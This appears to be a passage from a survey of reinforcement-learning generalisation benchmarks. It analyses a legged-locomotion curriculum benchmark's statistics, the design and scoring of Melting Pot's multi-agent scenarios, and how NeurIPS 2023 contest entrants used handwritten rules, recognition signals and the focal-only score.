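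In each episode the robot receives a command to walk at a certain speed and direction. It succeeds if it never falls and ends at least a set distance, scaled to its size, from its starting point. The policy has no view of the terrain, so it can only react to stairs and gaps as the robot's legs meet them.

### Eight parameters and two test sets

Eight numbers describe the terrain of a level, and a seed fixes the random details. Five set the height of irregular bumps, the angle of slopes, the height of stairs, the width of gaps and the height of blocks. The other three set the horizontal size of the bumps, stairs and blocks. Slopes and stairs spread outwards in rings from a flat starting area, so the robot meets them whichever way it walks.

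Gilewicz and colleagues make milder versions of a random level by blending it with flat ground. If $\theta$ is the level's list of eight numbers and $\theta_{\text{flat}}$ is the list for flat ground, the version with difficulty $d$, between 0 and 1, has the numbers

$$(1 - d)\,\theta_{\text{flat}} + d\,\theta.$$

A staircase with 4 cm steps at full difficulty therefore has 1 cm steps at $d = 0.25$. The main random test has 2,048 levels at that difficulty. The structured suite has seven families of terrain, each at four strengths with 64 levels per strength, for a total of 1,792 levels. Levels within a family resemble each other, so the suite provides less information than 1,792 unrelated levels would. The suite's score is the average over the 28 combinations of family and strength.

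The table compares the strengths for a robot of reference size. Values in bold lie outside the full range from which the curricula draw.

| Feature | Full range | Random test, $d = 0.25$ | Structured suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | up to 5 cm | up to 1.25 cm | 2, 4, **6**, **8** cm |
| Stairs down | up to 8 cm | up to 2 cm | 2, 4, 6, 8 cm |
| Slope up | up to 18° | up to 4.5° | 5, 10, 15, **20**° |
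| Slope down | up to 20° | up to 5° | 5, 10, 15, 20° |
| Gaps (trenches in the suite) | up to 6 cm | up to 1.5 cm | 5, **10**, **15**, **20** cm |
| Bumps (waves in the suite) | up to 10 cm | up to 2.5 cm | 2, 4, 6, 8 cm |
| Blocks | up to 6 cm | up to 1.5 cm | 2, 4, 6, **8** cm |

### Rare combinations and some extrapolation

Gilewicz and colleagues call the suite out-of-distribution, but only 7 of its 28 combinations go beyond the listed training ranges. The other 21 have one feature at a familiar strength and none of the rest, so they are best described as unusual combinations inside the trained range. Random training seldom produces such terrain. In about one random level in 10,000, the other four features all have strengths in the tenth of their range nearest to zero. A run of a billion steps uses about 100,000 random levels, so it would contain about ten such levels for a given feature.

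The suite's trenches and waves differ from the training terrain more than they appear to from the numbers alone. Training gaps are always 15 cm deep and 60 cm apart, whereas the trenches are 10 cm deep and 50 cm apart, so even the 5 cm trench has a depth and spacing that never occurred in training. The waves also seem to be regular rings, whereas the training bumps are irregular.

The classification also depends on the curriculum. One of the fourteen curricula trains only on random levels at $d = 0.1$, where upward steps never exceed 0.5 cm and slopes never exceed 2°. For that curriculum, all 28 combinations are extrapolation, and so are most of the random test levels, which Gilewicz and colleagues call in-distribution. For a curriculum that draws from the full range, levels like those in the random test are rare, since only one random level in 1,024 has all five strengths that low.

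Test designers can avoid some of this ambiguity by saying what each terrain is meant to test. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) includes a test terrain that combines sparse footholds with climbing, which the robots had practised separately, and labels it a test of compositional generalisation.

### The disagreement

On W01-TEK and Spot, the same method has the highest average on both test sets, but on the other three robots the best method differs between the test sets. In the table below, "terrain curriculum" is a method from robotics practice that moves the robot to harder or easier versions of a terrain depending on how well it walked. "Learnability replay" is a version of PLR that scores levels by $p(1-p)$, and "ACCEL-LP" is a version of ACCEL that scores them by how much the agent's return has changed since it last visited the level.

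| Robot | Leader on random levels | Random | Structured | Leader on structured levels | Random | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP | 64.0% | 40.4% | Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Go2 | Terrain curriculum | 34.1% | 27.7% | ACCEL | 27.8% | 33.4% |
| Barkour | Terrain curriculum | 60.1% | 42.8% | Learnability replay | 31.1% | 45.2% |

A change of leader is weak evidence by itself, because two methods with nearly equal averages can swap places by chance. On Go1, the terrain curriculum is not significantly behind on random levels, and on Barkour it is not significantly behind on structured ones. Choosing it for either robot would have given close to the best result on both tests.

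For other pairs of methods, the results on random and structured levels differ far more clearly. On Go1, training on easy random levels scores 61.6% on the random test and the terrain curriculum scores 62.3%, but on the structured suite they score 38.6% and 45.8%. The standard deviation between runs on the suite is under one percentage point for both, so chance can't plausibly explain the 7.2-point difference. On Barkour, easy random training beats learnability replay 59.5% to 31.1% on random levels but loses 28.3% to 45.2% on structured ones.

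The test set also affects the answer to the question in the paper's title. On Go1, full-range random training scores 34.9% on the random test, and the best curriculum scores 29.1 points more. Training on easy random levels without a curriculum gains 26.7 of those points. On the structured suite, the best method leads full-range random training by 15.6 points, and easy random training gains only 8.4 of them. A researcher who used only the random test might conclude that training on easy levels explains nearly all of the improvement.

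### Structure or strength?

The random levels combine many weak features, while each structured level has one feature that is usually stronger than anything in the random levels. Gilewicz and colleagues also measured how strong each feature could get on otherwise flat terrain before a policy's success rate fell below 50%, and the results suggest why the rankings differ.

On Barkour, eight of the fourteen methods could not cross even 1 cm gaps in any training run, and they scored 21% to 36% on the random test. The other six, which crossed narrow gaps in at least some runs, scored 51% to 60%. Almost every random level contains gaps, which become narrower at low difficulty but stay 15 cm deep, so this weakness can hurt performance on almost any random level. In the structured suite, it can affect only the trenches, which make up a seventh of the score. Learnability replay is among the eight,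 but it handles the highest upward stairs and blocks of any method on Barkour, which the structured suite rewards.

On Go1, policies from easy random training and from the terrain curriculum handle gaps equally well. The curriculum policy can climb higher upward stairs (up to 4.1 cm, against 3.5 cm) and higher blocks (up to 4.0 cm, against 3.5 cm). The suite includes both features at 4 cm, but the random test has no upward stairs above 1.25 cm and no blocks above 1.5 cm, so it is unlikely to reveal the difference.

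Both methods are also close to the ceiling on Go1's random test, at 61.6% and 62.3%, so a better method has little room to score higher. The commands include turning, so a robot that follows them perfectly may circle back towards its starting point. Gilewicz and colleagues estimate that perfect walking would reach the required distance in only about 70% of Go1's levels.

On Go1 and Go2, the leader on the structured suite also leads on random levels at full difficulty, though it succeeds only 19.1% of the time on Go1 and 4.4% on Go2. The disagreement on these robots may therefore be due as much to difficulty as to structure. Separating the two effects would require structured levels as easy as the random levels where the winners differ.

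The mix of test terrain also matters in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), which compares curricula on another quadruped, ANYmal-D. At one test setting, its new method had a failure rate of 4.81%, compared with 6.19% for the strongest rival. At a setting with more hard terrain, the difference was smaller, with rates of 6.69% and 7.19%.

### How a failed training run can help a method

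For each robot and test set, Gilewicz and colleagues report a *top group*: the method with the best average and every method not significantly below it. They use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both methods vary equally between runs. If $\bar x$ is a method's average, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its number of training runs, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}.$$

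A method stays in the group if, assuming the true averages are equal, the probability of a difference at least this large is 5% or more. Since $s$ is in the denominator, a method whose runs vary widely can be far behind and still stay in the group.

This happened on W01-TEK's random test, where the best method averaged 91.2% with a standard deviation of 0.4. Easy random training averaged 90.2 ± 0.7, which gives $t \approx 2.8$. This is above the threshold of about 2.4 for that comparison, so the method is excluded from the group that the test can't distinguish from the best. A variant of PAIRED in which the two agents learn to imitate each other averaged 70.3 ± 26.4. It is included in the group despite being 20.9 points behind, because its $t$ is about 1.8, below its threshold of 2.8.

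The variant's results on single features are consistent with four working runs and one failed run. For instance, it managed bumps of 8.0 ± 4.5 cm, which is what four runs at the 10 cm maximum and one at zero would give. If the four working runs scored equally on the random test, each scored about 82%. A fifth run at that level would have raised the average, but it would also have removed the scatter and almost certainly put the method out of the top group.

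Membership therefore doesn't show that a method equals the leader, as Gilewicz and colleagues themselves point out. With five runs, a test can detect only large differences. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) ran two well-known algorithms 192 times each and found a clear difference. They calculated that with five runs of each, the difference would have to be three to four times larger for Welch's test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

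The benchmark has 20 top groups, one for each robot on each of four test sets (three difficulties of random terrain and the structured suite). Forming these groups involved 260 comparisons with a leader. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recommends correcting for multiple comparisons, but Gilewicz and colleagues did not do so. A correction would make it harder to exclude a method and so enlarge the groups. The terrain curriculum belongs to 13 of the 20 groups, ACCEL to 11 and full-range random training to none. The counts of 13 and 11 are how often the statistical test failed to rule out each method, not how often each was best.

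### Scoring the worst quarter without counting bad luck

The benchmark also reports success on the worst quarter of the random levels, a version of the CVaR measure from the maze experiments. Each policy gets two passes over the levels, with four episodes per level in each pass. Picking the quarter of levels with the lowest success in a pass and averaging those same results would count some levels as hard when the policy was only unlucky on them.

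Suppose there are 2,000 levels and the policy's true success rate is 0.5 on every one. No level is harder than another, so the worst quarter should also score 0.5. The number of successes in four episodes follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(0) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16}, \qquad P(1) = 4\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{4}{16}.$$

On average, 125 levels will have no successes and 500 will have one. The worst 500 levels therefore consist of all 125 with no successes and 375 of those with one, and their average success rate is

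$$\frac{125 \times 0 + 375 \times 0.25}{500} = 0.1875.$$

Gilewicz and colleagues found this value, 0.19, in a simulation. The policy has no serious weakness, though it appears to have one on a quarter of the levels.

Their remedy is *cross-fitting*. They rank the levels on the first pass and score the worst quarter on the second, then do the reverse and average the two scores. The chance failures that put a level in the worst group don't carry over to the other pass, where its true success rate is still 0.5. In the simulation, the cross-fitted score was 0.49. Rutherford and colleagues' second round of episodes serves the same purpose. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) also uses cross-fitting to estimate how a model performs on the worst-off part of a population.

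Cross-fitting is exact here only because all the levels are equally hard. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) analyses the related problem of estimating the highest average among several options. Choosing an option and scoring it on the same data tends to overestimate that average, while splitting the data tends to underestimate it. The underestimate disappears when the procedure can't pick an inferior option, as when all the options are equally good. These biases reverse when estimating the score of the worst group, so cross-fitting tends to make a policy look more robust than it is.

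The error can be large. Suppose a quarter of the levels have a true success rate of 0.25 and the rest have 0.75. With only four episodes per level, chance will place some easy levels in the worst group and leave some hard ones out. The same binomial calculation as before gives 0.20 for the naive method and 0.37 for cross-fitting, while the true value is 0.25. More episodes per level would reduce both errors.

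The best method on W01-TEK scores 91.2% both overall and on its cross-fitted worst quarter, so its failures probably come from chance events such as awkward commands rather than from particular terrains. On Barkour, the terrain curriculum falls from 60.1% overall to 51.9% on its worst quarter, and learnability replay falls from 31.1% to 19.4%. Except on Spot, every method in the top group for the worst quarter is also in the top group for the overall average. The methods that solve more levels therefore don't seem to do so by doing worse on the hardest ones.

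### Limits of the comparison

Gilewicz and colleagues limit their conclusions to one learning algorithm and one training budget per robot. On Go1 and Barkour, success was still rising when training stopped, so longer runs could change the ranking of the methods. Some of the methods also differ from their original versions. For example, learnability replay uses PLR's store of levels, while the original Sampling For Learnability regularly rebuilds its store from a large random sample.

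A robot's build also affects how many levels it can solve under any curriculum. The researchers chose the terrain ranges using the W01-TEK robot, on which full-range random training solves 84.5% of the random test levels, compared with 15% to 35% on the other robots. They therefore compare methods separately for each robot and advise against pooling the rankings across robots.

The rankings on random levels are broadly similar on four of the robots but unrelated or reversed on Spot, where all fourteen methods score between 14.1% and 17.9%. The PAIRED variant with mutual imitation scores highest on every test set on Spot but solves 0.2% of the random test levels on Go2. The best curriculum in these results therefore depends on the robot as well as the test set. Gilewicz and colleagues recommend reporting any new curriculum on both random and structured terrain.

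## Melting Pot: the same world with unfamiliar players

The suites described so far changed the layout, the look or the ground, and any opponents were built into the game. Melting Pot keeps the physical world the same and changes the other players. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues designed it for groups of agents that learn together in one environment (*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, 2021). Such agents can come to depend on each other's habits and fail with other players. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a maker of self-driving cars, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic.

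Melting Pot builds its tests by the rule "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario". The *substrate* is the physical part of the world: the map, the objects and the rules by which they move. The *background population* is the unfamiliar players, called bots, and the *focal population* is the agents being tested. Researchers may train the focal agents in the substrate for any length of time and by any method, but the agents never meet the bots before the test. The test is zero-shot, so the agents can adjust to the bots only within an episode, which usually lasts 1,000 steps.

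In a game with several players, each player's behaviour is part of the others' environment, so a new set of bots turns an existing game into a new scenario. This makes new tests easy to create, whereas a new single-player test can take as much work as a new computer game.

In Clean Up, one of the substrates, seven players share an orchard and a river. Players earn one point for each apple they collect. The river gets dirtier at a constant rate. Pollution slows the growth of apples and, beyond a certain level, stops it. Players can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard to do it and earn no points for cleaning. Each player would therefore do best in the short run by collecting apples while the others clean.

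### Residents, visitors and copies

In *resident* mode, focal agents outnumber bots. One Clean Up scenario puts four focal agents with three bots that eat apples and never clean, to test whether the group's cooperation survives a large minority of free riders. In *visitor* mode, bots outnumber focal agents. In one scenario, three focal agents join four bots that spend most of their time cleaning, so the visitors should eat. In another, the four bots switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, and the visitors do better by taking on whichever task the bots are not doing. Some scenarios in other substrates have equal numbers of focal agents and bots.

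In a *universalisation* test, the evaluator draws one policy from the focal population and gives a copy to every player, with no bots, to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Researchers could easily build this situation into training, so Leibo and colleagues use it to diagnose failures and don't count it as a test of generalisation.

The main score is the focal agents' average return. In a scenario with $N$ players, $m$ of them focal, let $c_i$ be 1 if player $i$ is focal and 0 if it is a bot, and let $R_i$ be the player's return. Then

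$$\bar R_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i],$$

where the expectation covers both chance events in the game and the random choice of policies.

The formula excludes the bots' returns, so it does not measure how the focal agents affect them. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, a focal agent joins seven bots that always cooperate, and it scores highest by exploiting them. Leibo and colleagues suggest also reporting the bots' average return and how equal their returns are, as a sign of how the agents might affect people.

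Choosing policies at random makes the test harder for a group with a fixed division of labour. Suppose one of seven trained agents does all the cleaning and is present in every training episode. In a scenario with four focal players, the evaluator draws each player's policy independently from the seven, so the cleaner is missing with probability $(6/7)^4$, or 54% of the time. Such a group could do badly even if the bots behaved just like its missing members. A drop in performance from training to test can therefore come from the random selection of familiar agents as well as from the unfamiliar bots.

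### Making the background players

The designers describe how a bot should behave, then train it with a special reward for that behaviour. The software can report events such as one player zapping another, so the reward can use information that the focal agents never receive. If a single reward can't produce the behaviour, the designers train the bot on several simple goals and write a short program that switches between them. They used this method to make the Clean Up bots that clean only when others are cleaning.

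For one substrate, the designers needed bots with a skill that no existing agent could learn. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, apples grow in rooms with two entrances, and it takes two players to defend a room. Each has to trust the other to guard one entrance and leave enough apples for more to grow. During training, the designers penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. The bots learned to stay on one side and guard the nearest entrance, which made them reliable partners even though they had no general concept of trust.

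A bot also has to cope with focal agents it has never met. The designers therefore trained bots alongside others likely to resemble future focal agents. They then watched each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and rejected those that did not behave as intended. These checks can't cover every focal agent, so a bot might still behave oddly in the test.

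### The 2021 experiment

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. A3C was an established general-purpose method, V-MPO was a newer one with strong single-player results, and OPRE was designed for games with several players. Except in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, they also trained *prosocial* versions, which received the group's average reward instead of their own. Every agent trained for a billion steps.

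Each algorithm was trained once on each substrate. A run produced as many agents as the game had players, but they learned together, so they don't count as independent repetitions. The results can't show how much of a difference on any one substrate was due to chance.

For comparison, the researchers ran an agent that acted at random and a set of *exploiters*, A3C agents each trained directly on a single test scenario. The table gives average focal returns in Clean Up for V-MPO and the exploiters.

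| Focal agents + bots | What the bots do | V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 0 (as in training) | | 0.0 | 188.6 | |
| 3 + 4 | Clean, and rarely eat | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
| 4 + 3 | Eat, and never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| 3 + 4 | Take turns, cleaning first | 137.7 | 185.1 | 385.9 |
| 3 + 4 | Take turns, eating first | 93.9 | 159.3 | 225.6 |
| 6 + 1 | Cleans if at least one other player does | 65.8 | 250.5 | 160.3 |
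| 5 + 2 | Clean if at least two other players do | 81.8 | 271.7 | 256.1 |
| 7 copies of one agent | | 0.9 | 13.5 | |

Ordinary V-MPO agents earned nothing among themselves because they didn't keep the river clean enough for apples to grow. With four bots cleaning for them, they earned 280.5. The generalisation gap of −280.5 reflects only how much easier the bots made the game. The exploiters still earned more than twice as much in that scenario. The V-MPO agents had probably had little practice at collecting apples, so part of their shortfall may have come from being bad at that rather than from a lack of social skill.

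The prosocial agents had learned to keep the orchard going, but their return fell from 188.6 to 28.4 when three free riders joined. It fell further, to 13.5, when all seven players were copies of one agent, as you would expect if some agents had specialised in cleaning and others in eating. Specialisation is clearest in a chemistry game where players have to keep two cycles of reactions running. OPRE averaged 237.9 in training and 139 to 178 in the scenarios with bots, but only 1.5 when every player was a copy of one agent.

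Several other groups scored well in training and badly with strangers. In Stag Hunt, players gather resources that commit them to "stag" or "hare" and confront each other in pairs. Two stag players earn 4 each, a hare player always earns 2, and a stag player who meets a hare player earns nothing. In training, prosocial OPRE averaged 41.6 and ordinary OPRE averaged 29.5. As a lone visitor among hare players, prosocial OPRE averaged 2.4, close to the random agent's 1.3, while ordinary OPRE averaged 26.4. Leibo and colleagues conclude that prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate and so became easy to exploit.

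Exploitation can't be the whole explanation, because prosocial OPRE also did worse among cooperative bots that played stag, averaging 16.4 compared with 34.1 for ordinary OPRE. A visitor that always cooperated should have done well there. Leibo and colleagues note that agents trained on shared rewards can also earn them from other players' efforts and learn to do little themselves. This would hurt a lone visitor even among cooperative bots, since only its own return counts.

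In both versions of Collaborative Cooking, where players prepare dishes together in a kitchen, every group had a training return of zero, whichever algorithm trained it. But when one A3C agent joined three trained bots in the kitchen divided by a counter, it averaged 211.7. A random agent averaged 198.6 in the same role, so the bots were evidently doing nearly all the cooking. V-MPO averaged 125.0, well below the random agent.

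### Scores between the worst agent and the best

Returns differ enormously between substrates, so Leibo and colleagues rescaled them within each scenario:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}.$$

This resembles the normalised return in Procgen, but the agents being compared set both ends of the scale. The random agent was meant to provide a rough lower bound and the exploiter a rough upper bound, and they often did.

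The exploiter is an unreliable ceiling for two reasons. First, it learns to maximise its own reward, so a group of exploiters can ruin a resource that they all need. In Clean Up with three free riders, the exploiters earned nothing, even though they had trained on that scenario. Second, an exploiter faces fully trained bots from its first episode, whereas agents that learn together start equally unskilled and improve at a similar pace. In King of the Hill, two teams fight for control of an area, and a team can gain or lose up to one point per step. Against one team of bots, the exploiters averaged −990.4, the same as the random agent.

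When the exploiter fails, the best of the other agents sets the maximum score. V-MPO averaged −3.2 against those bots and therefore received a score of 1, although it only broke even. The bots had also been trained with V-MPO, using the game's ordinary reward. The focal agents had never met these bots, but both came from much the same training process.

An agent's score can also change when somebody adds or removes a competitor. In Commons Harvest: Open, a patch of apples stops regrowing once players strip it bare. With two greedy, aggressive bots among the 16 players, A3C averaged 16.1, the random agent 10.1 and prosocial V-MPO 24.5, the best result. A3C's score is therefore

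$$\frac{16.1 - 10.1}{24.5 - 10.1} = 0.42.$$

Without the prosocial agents, the best return would have been 16.2, from ordinary V-MPO, and A3C would have scored 0.98 for the same play.

### What version 2.0 changed

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. They added support for roles, so players in one game can have different tastes, views or available actions. They also ran each algorithm three times on each substrate.

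The ranking of the algorithms changed. In 2021 V-MPO had the best average, followed by OPRE and A3C. In the new experiment A3C, now called ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is PopArt, which rescales an agent's estimates of future reward so that the same settings work in games with very different scoring. Only V-MPO had it in 2021, but all three had it in the new experiment. V-MPO's earlier lead may therefore have been due more to PopArt than to its way of learning, though the scenarios, hardware and settings had also changed.

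The finding about prosocial agents also became less clear. They still had lower averages overall, but they performed best in several substrates, including Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma, two of the games where they had done badly with strangers in 2021. The new versions of the games have different scenarios, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the earlier one is now a weak basis for a general claim about shared rewards.

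Even scenarios that kept their names sometimes changed between versions. In the Clean Up scenario with six focal agents and one bot, the 2021 bot cleans if one other player is cleaning, while the newer bot waits until two are. Bots that take turns now switch every 200 steps instead of every 250. Scores from the two versions shouldn't be compared.

Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which the original exploiter did no better than the random agent, and they warn that this makes the other agents' scores look too high. In five of these scenarios, all in a game based on rock, paper, scissors, they replaced the original exploiter with an OPRE exploiter that did well.

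The floor, set by random players, also caused trouble in Coins. Each of the two players earns a point for any coin they pick up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Random players collect coins of both colours and end up with a large negative return, so every trained agent looks good by comparison, even though none learned to cooperate.

Cooking scores stayed close to those of a random agent. Agapiou and colleagues explain that earlier researchers usually added training rewards to guide agents through this kind of game, but that they themselves left these out to treat all substrates alike. Without such rewards, agents rarely discover how to make a dish, so the low scores are weak evidence about whether agents that can cook would work well with strangers. In some kitchens, the random agent even got the best score alongside a skilled bot, because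 it stayed out of the bot's way.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Later researchers have mostly worked with only a few substrates. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Distillation*, trained agents alongside partners that alternately imitated the agents' past behaviour and moved away from it. They tested this method and five others on 25 scenarios, five from each of five substrates, and theirs scored 1.00 in 22 of them.

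Feng and colleagues scaled returns between the best and worst of the six methods, without a random agent or an exploiter. A score of 1.00 therefore means only that the method was the best of the six, and the scores don't show how close any method came to playing well. This scale has the same weakness as the one in Coins. RandNet had the lowest return in 23 of the 25 scenarios and so set the zero point, which raised the other methods' scores.

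*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that estimates where an out-of-sight partner is and what it will do next. In a two-player version of Coop Mining, where players can dig iron alone or gold together, the agent's unscaled return averaged 213.5 with three official bots, compared with 171.3 and 153.1 for two rival methods. The comparison is easy to read but narrow, since it covers one substrate and three bots.

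*Hypothetical Minds* (2024) tested a language-model agent directly on 30 scenarios in four substrates, with no information in its prompts about the strategies it would face. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies Melting Pot's split between substrate and background population, and its resident and visitor modes, to agents that interact through language.

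Other papers use Melting Pot for different tests:

- Toledo and Prorok (2024), in *CoDreamer*, trained and evaluated agents on the original games and left out the held-out scenarios, because they were studying cooperation within a group.
- *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains on five games and tests on a sixth, so the game is unfamiliar as well as the players.
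- *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) holds out personas, the characters that its agents are supposed to play. It trains on ten, tests on two and uses its own measures of success.

A fixed scale would make results easier to compare. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which reanalyses entries to a Melting Pot contest, measures them against the range of the 2.0 baselines. An entry scores above 1 if it beats the best baseline and below 0 if it does worse than the worst one. Adding an entry doesn't change the other scores, although the faults of the original baselines remain in the scale.

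### Known worlds and designed strangers

A good Clean Up score is evidence that agents can adjust to certain kinds of player in Clean Up, but not that they can do well in another substrate. The 2021 agents usually couldn't even run in another one, since substrates can differ in what agents observe and which actions they have. Each algorithm trained a new group of agents for every substrate, so an average over the suite describes the algorithm, as in the Procgen competition, not any one group.

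The unfamiliar players are also less varied than the number of scenarios might suggest. Most are reinforcement learning agents from one laboratory, trained on rewards that the designers chose. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) examines how much such limited variety can matter in a different game, sorting unseen partners into four families by the procedure that produced them. For agents trained by two existing methods, scores depended on whether the unseen partners came from the same procedure as the agents' training partners. An agent can therefore do well with new partners of a familiar kind but less well with other kinds.

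Melting Pot's background players are all bots, though Leibo and colleagues wanted agents that could deal with unfamiliar humans. Yang and colleagues tested their method with 66 people, who earned more with it than with two rival agents and most often ranked it first. But the test used a cooking game called Burrito, so it doesn't show that success with Melting Pot's bots carries over to people.

Playing with new human participants is the most direct test, as *Moving Out* (2025) points out, but every repetition needs new participants. As a reproducible substitute, the paper divides recordings of human play into two groups, with different people in each, trains one model on each group, and has the two models play together. Models did worse with a partner trained on the other group's recordings than with one trained on their own group's. The substitute still tests agents against imitations of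 people, which may not react as a person would to a partner that behaves strangely.

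## The Melting Pot and Concordia contests: hidden scenarios and known worlds

Most of the Melting Pot results so far came from general learning algorithms. Contest entrants have a reason to fit their agents to the test as closely as the rules allow, so a contest can show which parts of a held-out suite people can exploit. In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe the contest they ran for NeurIPS 2023, which drew more than 600 participants.

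The contest used Clean Up and three other substrates. The Prisoner's Dilemma game works like Stag Hunt, except that its eight players gather resources for cooperating or defecting. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant berries, which ripen faster when one colour dominates, but the players prefer different colours. In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls with a beam and can break into each other's rooms and eliminate each other.

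Entrants submitted one population for each substrate, according to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest. The organisers scored each scenario on the fixed scale described earlier, where 1 is the score of the best Melting Pot 2.0 baseline. They averaged these scores within each substrate and then across the four substrates.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
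|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 hidden | up to 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the development phase, entrants had the scenario code and details of the bots. In the practice phase, they received only scores, but they could still change their agents and submit twice a day for ten days. Each team then chose up to three of its earlier submissions for the final, and its best result counted.

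The 12 practice scenarios were part of the final 51, so a team could compare up to 20 versions of its agents on almost a quarter of the final suite. This creates a risk of environment overfitting, as with the mazes that researchers used for tuning. A separate score for the other 39 scenarios would help show how much this affected the results.

Those 39 were also fairly familiar. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* explains that the organisers drew the hidden scenarios from the same distribution as the public ones. They varied such things as the number of focal agents and the mix of bots. Trivedi and colleagues later suspected that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had expected.

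### A winner written by hand

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for its agents in each substrate and trained nothing. This was possible because each game had the same map, objects, controls and rules in the public and hidden scenarios. The team could watch its agents play, find a weakness, change one of the agents' rules and expect the change to work in the final. Trivedi and colleagues credit much of the team's success to this refinement, and think trained agents might have had the advantage if the games had been harder to understand.

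In Clean Up, the Marlshmallows agents first lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others went to eat apples. A cleaner switched to eating if it had seen no dirt for 20 steps or had seen enough other players in the water. Every agent had the same rules and could take either role, so a random draw of focal players could not leave out the only cleaner.

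The rules also let the agents recognise each other. In Territory: Rooms, each agent began by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour did not do the same, the agent treated it as a bot. Agents that met later fired the beam as a greeting. A player that fired it more than eight times had to be a bot, since a focal agent had only eight other players to greet.

At least two other leading teams tried something similar. Monkey_king's agents lined up in Clean Up's river by step 30, counted their teammates and divided the work accordingly. Rookie planned to turn its agents blue in Allelopathic Harvest, but confused the codes for red and blue and discovered the mistake only on the last day. These signals complied with the contest's rule that agents could communicate only through their visible actions.

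A signal like this makes part of the test much easier because it lets the agents identify strangers immediately, although they still don't know how those strangers will behave. The trick would fail against a bot that copied the signal, but the organisers describe no such bots.

The Melting Pot contest nominally evaluated a function that takes a substrate and produces a population. But the organisers collected finished populations for four substrates that everyone knew, so they could not test whether a team's method worked on any others. Marlshmallows, for example, would have had to write more rules to produce a policy for a fifth substrate. The 2020 Procgen competition avoided this problem by using hidden games, for which nobody could have written rules in advance.

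### The score ignored the bots

The organisers wanted agents that achieve their goals in ways that also promote social welfare. They chose scenarios in which an agent could do both, but they kept Melting Pot's usual focal score, so an entry could also win in ways that left the bots worse off.

Many agents exploited the distinction between focal and background players. Teams with high focal returns often left the bots with low returns, especially when the agents followed handwritten rules. In one Territory: Rooms episode, two focal agents worked together to kill the only bot and then shared the territory. Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the distinction, and they had not considered handwritten agents.

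The average also hid the fact that the top two teams excelled in a few substrates and did badly in others. Scores could rise far above 1, so one very high score could make up for several poor ones. For example, a team that scored 2.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 would fall short of the best baseline in three of four substrates, but its average of 1.25 would beat a team that scored 1.2 in all four. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams by substrate and used several measures of welfare.

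### Inferring abilities from scenario labels

Low returns for the bots show that an entry did not help them, but not which social skills it lacked. *Beyond the high score* tried to infer these skills with a *measurement layout*, a statistical model that estimates an agent's abilities from its scores and each scenario's demands.

Trivedi and colleagues had labelled all 51 hidden scenarios with 16 possible demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, marking each as present or absent. Partner choice, time pressure and ostracism always occurred together, as did teaching and sanctioning. The reanalysis kept one label from each of these groups and dropped every label that was not associated with lower scores. The seven remaining labels were welcoming newcomers, being a visitor, time pressure, following conventions, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

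The researchers fitted a separate model to each entry. It has an ability $\theta_j$ for each demand $j$ and a *base chance* $\rho$, which stands in for the ability when a demand is absent. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be 1 if scenario $i$ has demand $j$ and 0 otherwise. The predicted score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\left[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\right].$$

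Because the model multiplies the seven terms, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. The next table applies the formula to the average estimates for one entry from the winning team and one from Team 4.

| Demands in the scenario | Winning team | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Visitor only | 0.33 | 0.14 |

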